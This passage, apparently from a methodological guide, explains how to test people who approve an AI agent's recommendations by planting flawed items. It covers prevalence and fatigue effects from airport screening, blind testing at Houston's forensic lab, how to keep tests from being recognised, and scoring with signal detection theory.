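The game probably shows a steeper fall because it measured how often each particular object appeared. A player may see many threats but hardly ever one of those 30. The same can happen in a seeded test. If 10% of the shop's recommendations are flawed but only one flaw in 100 is an excessive permission, the clerks see that type once in 1,000 items, and their overall catch rate will be a poor measure of how well they catch it. The tester should therefore set a frequency for each type of flaw as well as an overall one.

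### Time on task and workload

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a stretch. The limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which performance often drops after 15 to 20 minutes. In Buser's experiment, screeners showed no such drop over a full hour. Half of them took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and half worked straight through. The two groups detected threats about equally well, although those without breaks reported more distress.

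Buser also followed screeners at an international airport for four months. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time, and saw over 6,000 projected threats among about 250,000 images. Their catch rate fell during a session only when they were handling many images per minute. (The dissertation prints this interaction with a positive sign, which would mean the reverse. The sign is probably a misprint, because the abstract and discussion both describe a fall under high workload.) The screeners also sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster as the session went on.

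These screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and on average they stopped after 35 minutes. The results for the last part of the hour come from people who felt able to continue, so they may understate how much a compulsory hour would harm performance. Screeners who answered a questionnaire put the ideal session length at about 32 minutes on average, so most of them would probably not have wanted a compulsory hour.

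Buser reports that Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in 2016. They studied sessions of up to 30 minutes at another international airport and found that the catch rate fell by 2 percentage points, but only in the busier half of sessions, where screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. They had no data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners were getting worse at recognising threats or becoming less willing to report them. There is some evidence for the second explanation over longer periods. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, screeners had fewer catches and fewer false alarms in the fourth hour than in the first.

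The screeners' fall of 2 points in half an hour is much smaller than the fall of about 12 points after 50 or more prompts in Anthropic's coding trial, even though a screener at 5.4 images a minute sees 50 images in about nine minutes. Screeners have training, know that missing a weapon could be disastrous and regularly see projected threats, while Anthropic's testers had none of these reasons to keep reading. Neither figure is a safe guide to the decline in a supervisor who approves commands all day, so an employer would have to measure it.

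The airport results suggest that pace deserves at least as much attention as session length. A test that gives supervisors two minutes for each item is a poor guide to how they will perform in a job that gives them 20 seconds. Differences between screeners also mattered in Buser's field study, explaining 9.9% of the variation in the catch rate, while time on task, workload, the date and the time of day together explained 1.8%.

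### An AI that gets steadily worse

So far, the flaws have been isolated mistakes by an agent that otherwise works normally, but sometimes the agent itself breaks. If the refund agent lost access to delivery dates and began guessing them, a clerk would need to reject the bad refunds, and somebody would also need to notice the pattern and stop the agent.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited the advice so that its accuracy fell in steps.

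| Recordings | Advice that was correct |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% |
| 21 to 30 | 50% |
| 31 to 40 | 0% |

For the last ten recordings, each sound also came with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the advice before classifying the sound. The others classified it first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

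Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also their catch rate there. In the first block, the AI system was right 90% of the time. To score only 81%, participants must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its correct advice, depending on how often they caught the one wrong recommendation.

Making a judgement before seeing the advice, as Ghanem recommends, did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The first group's initial judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so tiredness or harder recordings probably did not cause the decline. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so bad advice was leading them to abandon correct judgements.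 Their confidence in their initial judgements also dropped faster than their trust in the AI, which Schlicker and colleagues suggest is because they began to doubt themselves sooner than they doubted the system.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse. A test with single seeded errors could not have produced this result, because the AI system's reliability never changes in such a test. A stepwise test can also measure how many bad recommendations are made before someone reports a problem, and whether people end up doing worse with the AI system than without it.

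The early steps were harder to notice than they may seem. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and makes mistakes independently of the AI system. The two will disagree on about 2.6 of the first 10 recordings, 4.4 of the second 10, 5 of the third 10 and 8 of the last 10. A rise from three disagreements to four or five could easily be chance, and the doctor can't tell who was wrong each time. Eight disagreements in ten should have been a much clearer warning.

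The trial had no group whose advice stayed at 90%, so it didn't measure how many people would report a decline when there was none. An employer running a stepwise test should include such a group, since false alarms about an agent that hasn't deteriorated are also a problem. The steps were also steep and always in the same order, while a real agent might deteriorate slowly or recover for a while. For the refund agent, steps from 1% flawed to 5% and then 20% would be more believable, but each would need far more than ten recommendations, because at 1% a clerk would usually see no flaws in ten.

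### Placing the items

Flawed items should appear at random. If every hundredth recommendation is a test, a clerk who has just caught one can relax for the next 99. The simplest method is to give each recommendation the same small chance of being replaced, but then the number of tests varies a lot from person to person. A clerk who would get 20 on average might get anywhere from about 12 to 29. Alternatively, the tester can give everyone the same number of flawed items, scattered at random over the whole period, without telling anyone the total.

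If 20 seeded items are placed at random among 2,000 recommendations, the tester should expect about one pair within five recommendations of each other. The second item may be easier to catch because the clerk is still alert from the first, as Dissanayake's programmers seem to have been after a visible failure. A minimum gap of ten recommendations would prevent most of this, and a clerk could hardly exploit it because the average gap is 100.

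Each item should come early in the session for some people and late for others. Otherwise the catch rate might fall only because the later items were harder. In a separate exercise, the tester should also leave out the first 20 minutes or so, or analyse them separately, because Buser's screeners were still adjusting to the prevalence then. The session should last as long as an ordinary stretch of work. If clerks normally review refunds for two hours before lunch, a 30-minute test won't show what happens in the other 90 minutes.

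The tester can take the normal pace from the approval log. If clerks decide 30 refunds an hour on most days and 60 an hour after Christmas, the test should include both speeds, with enough seeded items at each to compare them. A live test covers both speeds without extra work if it runs through the busy weeks.

Live seeding also changes the job it measures by making flaws more common. If one recommendation in 200 is already flawed, adding one seeded item in 1,000 raises the prevalence from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Adding one in 50 raises it to about 2.5%, five times the natural rate. Airports deliberately project images of threats onto 1% to 4% of bags, partly because screeners find more threats when threats are more common. Airports keep that benefit as long as the system runs, but an employer that tests at a high rate for one month and then stops will have measured a level of vigilance that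 its staff may lose once the planted flaws disappear.

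## Keeping the supervisor from knowing which items are tests

A supervisor who recognises a test item will probably read it more carefully than the rest, so the catch rate will be too high. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 US study that sent laboratories some samples openly labelled as tests and others that looked like routine work. The laboratories made more errors, both false positives and false negatives, on the disguised samples.

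### What the tester can hide

A tester can hide that tests exist, when they take place, which items are tests, and what behaviour they measure. How much to hide depends on the purpose of the test.

| | Research study | Standing workplace programme | Qualifying exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **That tests exist** | Tell people they are in a study | Tell them | Tell them |
| **When they take place** | Hide the moment within the session | Hide | Tell them |
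| **Which items are flawed** | Hide | Hide | Hide, along with the number |
| **What the test measures** | Hide until the debriefing | Explain in general terms | Tell them |

Researchers often want to know how people behave when they aren't thinking about approvals. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, for example, knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Participants who learn the purpose afterwards can't take the same test again.

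Employers can't keep a testing programme secret for long, because the first clerk to report a planted refund will learn it was a test and tell the others. Announcing the programme may make everyone more careful, but that distorts the results only if the programme is temporary.

A qualifying exam measures what candidates can do when they try, so there is little reason to hide its purpose. The tester should still hide how many items are flawed, or candidates may stop looking once they have found that many.

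Supervisors should behave most naturally when they don't know that tests exist, but hiding this involves the most deception. An employer might consider it for a single baseline measurement before a programme begins. For most other purposes, it is enough to hide when tests occur and which items are tests.

### Covert tests at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, sends undercover testers through security with fake bombs and other threats. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2019) that airports had trouble keeping their own tests secret.

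In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests that local TSA staff had been running, and screeners did worse. TSA concluded that the local results had probably been too good, partly because the tests weren't really covert. It then set up a headquarters team to run some of the same scenarios as the local teams and compare the detection rates.

GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In each of the three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners detected fewer threats when the headquarters team tested them than when the other team did, and the gap was larger than TSA allowed. For checked baggage, the gap was within TSA's limit. The detection rates are classified, so the public version of the audit omits the size of the gap.

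The auditors also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test the auditors saw but failed many of the headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

Leaks may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams built their own fake threats, partly from materials they had to find themselves, and some of these threats may have been easier to detect. One possible reason for the better match in checked baggage is that the officers who screen it usually don't see the person who handed it in.

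A separate TSA inspection office takes stricter precautions. It tells the airport's security director about a test only shortly before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it has found no reliable way to stop news of the tests from spreading. Its testers have a cover story for their journey and can't return to the same airport for a set period. The office also discards a result if the officer has encountered the same test item before. With these precautions, each visit produces only a few results.

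An employer could copy the comparison between the two teams more cheaply by having local managers run most of the tests and an outside tester repeat a small sample. A much higher catch rate in the local tests would suggest a leak or easier items. Before 2018, a leak could only have made airport security directors' airports look better. TSA then made the gap between local and outside results part of the directors' annual appraisals, which gave them a reason to keep local tests secret.

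### Blind cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, announced in September 2015 that it had begun adding test samples to its toxicology work. Staff would know that tests existed but not which cases were tests. The center later extended the programme to drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence, aiming for tests to make up about 5% of each section's cases.

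A quality division outside the laboratory sections prepares the cases. It invents a suspect, picks a street address from an online map, obtains a genuine police case number and packs the evidence as the police would. Several officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division then tells the named officer about the test, so that the officer won't deny knowing about the case if an analyst calls with a question.

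By the end of 2018, the laboratory had completed 901 test cases. Analysts knew about 40 of these in advance because they were second opinions on firearms that the section had arranged openly. Of the other 861, analysts recognised 51 (5.9%) as tests.

| Type of work | Test cases completed | Recognised by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
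| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| DNA, digital and audio/video | 30 | 0 |

Most of the clues were small. The handwriting on some toxicology forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division's staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers were in the same batch. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold one, and an examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. In the fingerprint comparison case, the evidence log showed that the quality division had handled the item.

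Drug cases were harder to disguise because the first samples came from a commercial supplier and didn't look like drugs sold in Houston. The police later provided real drugs that were due for destruction. Two analysts who worked near each other also noticed that their results were almost identical, because they had received portions of the same sample. Supervisors now give portions of the same sample to analysts who don't sit together.

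Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. Recognising the tests can't explain this result, because it includes the 810 disguised cases that nobody reported recognising. But some analysts may have recognised a test without reporting it, so the 5.9% recognition rate is a minimum.

### Artificial-looking images of weapons

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) measured how much a visible imperfection in a test item affects the result. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images that threat image projection software had produced at a European airport. The screeners rated 14% of the images as artificial in general.

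They found more faults when asked about specific ones. In 17% of the images, the threat was in an unlikely position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, and in 15% it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. At least one of these faults appeared in 24% of the images. Another problem, found in 26%, was that the image showed something a terrorist would be unlikely to do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% of the images had a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario. This was true of 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

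These screeners knew that every image contained a fake threat, so their ratings measure how odd the images look to someone searching for faults rather than how often screeners recognise a test during normal work.

For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images, mixed with harmless ones, for threats. They missed threats at odd angles about 6.5 percentage points less often, but threats in unlikely positions were no easier to detect. The researchers suggest that an odd angle attracts attention before the screener knows what the object is, but that a screener can only notice a bomb passing through a heel after finding the bomb.

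Only about one image in six had an odd angle, so the effect on the overall result was small. The researchers estimate that removing this fault would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Simple, uncluttered bags inflated the airport's results much more than artificial-looking images did. When the researchers left out images of these bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 points.

The estimate depends on assumptions about how the features of an image affect one another, because the researchers used existing images instead of adding faults at random. The screeners also had no particular reason to look for signs of a test. At work, someone who has learned that crooked objects are usually fake may rely on that clue more than the screeners in the study did.

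The airport results suggest that, for a refund agent, slightly odd wording would do less damage than placing every flaw in a short, simple order. A tester can remove both problems by building complete cases in advance and checking them. Airports can also prepare whole images of bags with threats inside, but only where the screener can't see the real bag. Similarly, a clerk can discover that a prepared refund case is a test if the live system is open to them and has no record of the customer.

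### What gives a test item away

The same kinds of clue can appear in an agent's approval queue. Each needs its own countermeasure.

| Sign | How it might appear in the refund queue | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| **Odd wording or formatting** | The agent writes "$180.00" and the tester writes "$180" | Keep the agent's own text and change only the decisive fact |
| **Missing history** | The customer has no earlier orders or messages | Build the customer's whole record, and brief anyone the clerk might contact |
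| **Unusual timing** | Test items arrive on the hour or load more slowly | Insert them at random times and match the usual loading time |
| **No consequence** | A refused customer never complains, or an approved refund never reaches the accounts | Simulate the usual follow-up, and send some real refunds through the same extra check |
| **Talk among colleagues** | A clerk warns the others about the late coat | Give clerks different items over the same few days, and debrief them together |
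| **Reused items** | Staff remember the coat from last spring | Retire items after a debriefing and draw new ones from a reserve |

The safeguards for live tests prevent an approved item from having any real effect, and this is the hardest sign of a test to disguise. If the screen shows "held for checking" only after a test, clerks will soon learn what that means. Showing the same message for a small random share of real refunds would hide the tests, but it would delay a few customers' refunds.

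An outside party should hold the reserve of unused scenarios so that managers and staff can't leak them or train for them. If 20 clerks each receive 20 seeded items a year and no scenario goes to more than four clerks, the shop needs 100 scenarios a year. Clerks would probably recognise a reused scenario if only the customer's name had changed.

The outside party can also use the reserve to check for leaks, by releasing a few new scenarios in each round and mixing them with older ones of similar difficulty. If clerks catch 75% of the old scenarios and 50% of the new, they have probably learned the old ones, because a general improvement in their checking should have raised both rates.

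Before the first round, the tester can show a mix of real and planted cases to someone who knows the work but isn't on the team, and ask which are planted. If that person can pick them out, the supervisors probably can too.

### Blinding the scorer and the manager

A scorer has to decide whether a comment such as "check the date?" counts as catching a late return, whereas a click on "reject" needs no interpretation. The scorer may be more generous to a respected colleague, or to clerks who have just taken a course that the scorer designed. The scorer needs to know what was wrong with the item, but the tester can remove the clerk's name, the date of the response and any sign of who took the course.

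Scoring in Houston's firearms section relied heavily on judgement. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 test cases in which examiners decided whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 225 of 558 comparisons, the examiners answered "inconclusive" although the laboratory knew the correct answer. The section's manager, who had assessed the evidence before the test, judged the answers and accepted all 225 inconclusive ones as satisfactory.

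That may well have been right, because the section had deliberately chosen some poor-quality evidence and professional standards allow the answer. Still, the absence of errors would be more convincing if the scorer had not helped prepare the test. An independent scorer could often have checked the facts, because the section marked some bullets with invisible ultraviolet ink to record which gun had fired them.

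If two people score the answers, neither should see the other's verdict before reaching their own. A second examiner in the firearms section normally sees the first one's conclusions. When the section hid them, the two examiners disagreed in 8 of 40 cases. Neuman and colleagues found only one recorded disagreement over a comparison in the 51 test cases where the second examiner could see the conclusions. The two sets of cases weren't matched, and the section adopted its policy for resolving disagreements only in 2018, so the true difference may be smaller.

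The supervisor's line manager may also give a test away. A manager who knows the date may warn the team, lighten its workload or hover nearby, as the official at the airport did. A test that managers don't know about can also reveal their own mistakes. In one Houston drug case, both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint work.

Since 2017, Houston's case software has allowed the quality division to hide a test from everyone else. In fingerprint comparison, managers still assign most of the test cases so that no examiner sees the same false name repeatedly, but the division sometimes bypasses them. The refund shop could tell the manager only that tests will take place during the year. The person outside the team who can stop a live test would know the other details.

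### Measuring whether the blinding worked

To check how well the blinding worked, the tester can show each supervisor a sample of recent items at the end of a round, before any debriefing, and ask whether each item was a test, allowing "don't know" as an answer. Asking during the round would remind supervisors to look for tests.

Houston gives analysts a Starbucks gift card if they correctly identify a test while working on it, but a wrong guess costs them $1. Analysts must also give reasons for their guesses. If the card were worth $10, guessing would pay only when the chance that a case was a test exceeded about 9%, so random guessing would lose money if 5% of cases were tests. The reasons helped the quality division disguise tests better, but Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts unusually aware of the programme.

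Analysts correctly reported 5.9% of the tests as tests, but correct guesses alone are not enough to judge the blinding. If analysts had also reported 5.9% of real cases as tests, they would have had no ability to tell the two apart. One examiner correctly concluded that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

Clinical trials have the same problem when patients try to guess whether they received the drug or a placebo. The statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a simple blinding index for trials in 2004. It is calculated separately for each group:

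index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, 0 means that right and wrong guesses balanced, and −1 means that everyone guessed wrongly. Suppose the refund clerks judge 50 seeded items and 200 sound ones from the agent's ordinary work:

| | "Test" | "Real" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 seeded items** | 15 | 25 | 10 | (15 − 25) / 50 = −0.20 |
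| **200 sound items** | 10 | 150 | 40 | (150 − 10) / 200 = 0.70 |

Each index is misleading on its own, because clerks who know that tests are rare will usually answer "real". A clerk who always gave that answer would score −1 on the seeded items and 1 on the sound ones without recognising anything. The average of the two is more useful because it would be 0 for that clerk. Here the average is 0.25.

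The raw answers show the same result. Clerks labeled 30% of the seeded items as tests but only 5% of the sound ones. This gap of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, means the blinding has partly failed. The gap matches the average index here because the share of "don't know" answers is the same in both rows.

This comparison can mislead because a clerk may guess that a refund was a test from its obvious error, even if the item was otherwise perfectly disguised. Drug trials have the same problem, since patients may guess that they received the drug because they feel better. To check whether the disguise is working, the tester can also plant sound items, built in the same way as the flawed ones. If clerks label 5% of these sound items as tests, the same rate as for the agent's real work, the construction isn't giving the items away, but a rate of 20% would show that it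 is.

Guesses can also help show how much suspicion inflated the catch rate. Suppose the clerks caught 12 of the 15 seeded items they suspected and 14 of the other 35. They caught 52% overall but 40% of the items they didn't suspect. The 40% is probably too low, because it excludes some items that clerks suspected only after finding the flaw. With perfect blinding, the catch rate would likely fall between the two.

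### Deception, consent and trust

Secret tests deceive the people who take them. A clerk who spends ten minutes helping a fake customer may reasonably feel tricked. Employers also depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and staff may be less willing to do this if they think their employer is trying to catch them out. Repeated testing can also lower morale.

Much of the deception is unnecessary, however. An employer can announce that it will sometimes insert false recommendations, explain why, and say who will see the results, without revealing when or where they will appear. A clerk who later meets a test has not been misled about the job. Houston also announced its programme to the public.

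Consent is harder to obtain at work than in a study. A volunteer can agree to take part without knowing exactly what the researchers will measure, and can leave at any time. An employee may fear losing their job if they refuse, so European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees' consent is freely given. An employer in the EU usually needs another legal basis for recording the results, and must tell staff what it records and why. In Germany, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' performance. Other countries have different rules, which an employer should check before the first test.

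Research has its own rules on deception. US federal rules, which apply mainly to government-funded studies, let an ethics board waive full informed consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impractical without the waiver. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Riz à Porta and colleagues followed in their 2025 experiment, allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. The code also requires researchers to explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

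Debriefing is good practice in a workplace too. TSA's testers usually meet the screeners and their supervisors after a covert test to discuss what went well and review the correct procedure for anything they missed. Hunter and colleagues recommend also explaining the drill's purpose in these sessions. Clerks should learn which mistakes the tester planted, or they may blame the agent for errors it never made. The employer can delay the debriefing until everyone has finished the round, unless someone has drawn a dangerous conclusion from a test item.

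Staff will judge the programme largely by what happens to people who fail. US law bars an airport screener who fails a covert test from the task concerned until the screener completes remedial training, which is a serious but limited consequence. An office where a miss does less harm could promise not to discipline anyone for failing secret tests alone, and use an announced exam for decisions about individuals. The promise should be in the original notice, because staff have little reason to trust one made after the first failures.

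## Scoring the answers

A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a refund clerk who rejects every recommendation catches every flaw. Real supervisors are less extreme, but they differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger counted how often 333 airport screeners reported a threat in cabin bags that had no projected threat, and found rates from 0% to 19%. A few of these alarms may have been for real threats, which the software logged in the same way. Still, a screener who stops nearly one bag in five will catch some projected weapons by luck.

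The share of correct answers isn't a good measure of a supervisor's performance. In a test with 20 deliberately flawed recommendations and 200 sound ones, a supervisor who approves everything is right 91% of the time.

Both scores can mislead in the same experiment, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found with five AI models acting as reviewers. The models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same, but varied the account of how an AI assistant had supposedly checked its answer. In the harder version of the task, where customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the results were:

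| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad recommendations caught** | 99% | 100% |
| **Good recommendations rejected** | 39% | 60% |
| **Correct answers overall** | 80% | 70% |

The change doesn't show up in the catch rate. The share of correct answers falls, but that alone can't show whether the models had become worse at judging restaurants or just more suspicious. Greater suspicion fits better, since they still caught the bad recommendations. Chen and colleagues didn't test people on this task.

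### Separating ability from suspicion

Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example whether a listener can hear a faint tone.

In the theory, each recommendation makes the clerk suspicious to some degree. Flawed ones usually cause more suspicion than sound ones, but an honest refund sometimes looks odd and a bad one sometimes looks ordinary. A graph of how often each degree of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with the flawed recommendations to the right. The clerk sets a threshold and rejects every recommendation above it.

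The catch rate is the share of the flawed curve to the right of the line, and the false rejection rate is the share of the sound curve to the right of it. Moving the line to the left raises both rates. To catch more flaws without rejecting more sound items, the clerk has to get better at telling the two apart, for example by learning what a bad refund looks like. This moves the curves further apart.

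Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, measured from the point halfway between the centres:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

For a given percentage, the function z gives the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the centre. Half of the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

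A d′ of 0 means the clerk can't tell flawed items from sound ones. A clerk who rejects everything scores 0, because they reject flawed and sound items at the same rate. A positive c means the clerk is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means the clerk rejects readily.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this theory suits the oversight of AI because effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. Separating the two numbers helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they have become less willing to report a fault, which more training in recognising faults wouldn't fix.

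Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but for these the tester first has to choose a standard of fairness. If an agent shortlists 30% of male applicants and 20% of female ones, its list is unfair by a standard of equal shortlisting rates, but it may be fair by a standard that compares only equally qualified applicants. So the same list could be a seeded item in one test and a sound item in another.

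The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues builds on this account, treating monitoring as signal detection but intervention as a separate process. A seeded test records only the final decision, so a clerk who sees a flaw but isn't allowed to reject the refund will seem to have a low d′.

### Two supervisors with the same catch rate

Supervisors A and B each review 20 seeded items and 200 sound ones.

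| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeded items rejected** | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| **Sound items rejected** | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
| **d′** | 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 |
| **c** | −½ (0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40 | −½ (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16 |

A is much better than B at telling flawed items from sound ones, but B compensates by rejecting more items overall. The model predicts that B would catch only 39% of the flawed items if B rejected 5% of the sound ones, as A does, and that A would catch about 98% if A rejected 30% of the sound ones. With only 20 seeded items each, these scores are rough.

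The difference matters more at work, where flaws are rarer than in the test. Suppose both supervisors move to a job where 1% of recommendations are flawed, and their rates stay the same.

| In 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them flawed | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed items rejected** | 80 | 80 |
| **Sound items rejected** | 495 | 2,970 |
| **Share of rejections that are right** | 14% | 3% |

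In the test, 62% of A's rejections were right. At work the share falls to 14%, because sound items outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1. About one in 38 of B's rejections at work will be right, so whoever follows them up may soon stop taking them seriously. Both supervisors would probably reject less often at work than in the test, since people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare.

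The right value of c depends on the job. If A became more suspicious and rejected 30% of sound items, A would catch about 17.5 more flaws in every 10,000 recommendations but wrongly reject 2,475 more sound items. This is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does at least 140 times as much harm as a false rejection, which might be the case for commands that could wipe a database, but hardly for coat refunds.

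Chen and colleagues do a similar calculation for their AI reviewers. The detailed account makes the reviewers more suspicious, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. But half of the recommendations in their test were bad. If only 1% were bad and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

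### Escalations, partial corrections and late catches

Supervisors often do something other than accept or reject. The tester should decide how to score these answers before the test begins.

| What the supervisor does | How to score the decision | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalates the item** | As a rejection, for both seeded and sound items | The reason, and what the next person decided |
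| **Corrects part of the flaw** | As a catch, if the supervisor changed or questioned the flawed part | How much of the error remains |
| **Rejects a flawed item for the wrong reason** | As a rejection | The share of catches with the right reason |
| **Approves the item, then withdraws the approval** | As a rejection, if harm was still preventable | How long it took |

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged whether they were talking to a human or an AI and could answer "Not sure". The paper's formulas count that answer as neither a hit nor a false alarm, which has the same effect as counting it as "human". Counting a supervisor's escalation as an approval in the same way would be too harsh, because the escalation may well stop the action.

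A tester can also treat escalation as a middle answer between accepting and rejecting. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a tester can estimate more than one criterion from graded answers. Suppose that 10 of supervisor A's 16 catches are outright rejections and 6 are escalations, while 2 of the 10 false rejections are outright and 8 are escalations. Counting only outright rejections gives a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 1.16, compared with 2.49 and 0.40 when escalations count too. A's ability looks about the same either way, but A needs to be much more suspicious to reject an item than to escalate it.

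This works only if people escalate because they are unsure. A clerk who is certain a refund is wrong may escalate it because only a manager can refuse it. The form should therefore include a field for the reason. The tester should also report the escalation rate separately, since someone has to deal with every escalated item.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 experts who had rated teaching videos how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with each of an AI judge's ratings, 26 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. If an answer of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. The scale also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on this cutoff. A planted error received less agreement than a sound rating 77% of the time, compared with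 50% for guessing.

The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without one. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But the experts had given their ratings before they saw the AI's, and someone who notices that the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own rating. A low revision rate therefore isn't necessarily a failure here, though it would be for a clerk who started from the agent's recommendation.

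For partial corrections, the tester can calculate how much of the error the supervisor removed. If the agent recommends $1,800 for a $180 coat and the clerk changes it to $800, the error falls from $1,620 to $620, a reduction of 62%. Some flaws can't be partly corrected. For example, if the agent recommends paying the wrong customer, reducing the amount is still a mistake.

A clerk may reject the refund for the late coat because the customer's name looks suspicious. That stops the refund for now, but if the clerk gives that reason, the agent may confirm the name and recommend the refund again. Chen and colleagues therefore counted "right-reason hits", in which the reviewer named the criterion that the restaurant actually broke. About 98% of their AI reviewers' catches were right-reason hits.

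When calculating d′, the tester should still count a flawed recommendation as caught if the supervisor rejected it for the wrong reason. A clerk who rejects refunds for irrelevant reasons will reject sound ones too, and those false alarms already lower d′. Counting the catches as misses would penalise the clerk twice.

Checking reasons takes time, but software can help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used an AI model to compare participants' findings with a list of 36 inserted errors. The model was not shown who had written each finding. A finding counted as a match only if it identified the specific altered claim. The researchers ran the comparison five times for each participant, and all five runs agreed on 53 of the 54 findings. People settled two doubtful findings. The agreement between runs shows that the model was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake every time.

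Asking supervisors for a reason only when they reject an item makes approval the easier choice. The tester can avoid this by also asking after a random sample of approvals, or by waiting until the end of the round to ask.

Reviewers' reasons for false rejections are useful too. In about 60% of the false rejections in the harder version of Chen and colleagues' task, the reviewer complained of not being able to tell which restaurant the evidence described. When the researchers labelled the evidence, that complaint disappeared and false rejections fell sharply. An employer who saw only the false rejection rate might have blamed the reviewers for a problem caused by missing labels on the screen.

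The deadline for a late catch should depend on how long the supervisor would have to stop the action in the real job. Airport software counts a catch only if the screener responds within a set time, because the bag moves on. A refund clerk might have until the evening, when the payments go out, but an approved command may delete files immediately. The same deadline must apply to sound recommendations, so a clerk who approves a good refund and cancels it before then has made a false rejection.

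### Review time and requests for evidence

A very short review can show that somebody didn't read an item, but a long review is much weaker evidence that they did. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 120-word recommendation takes 30 seconds, so a clerk who approves it after two seconds can't have read it all.

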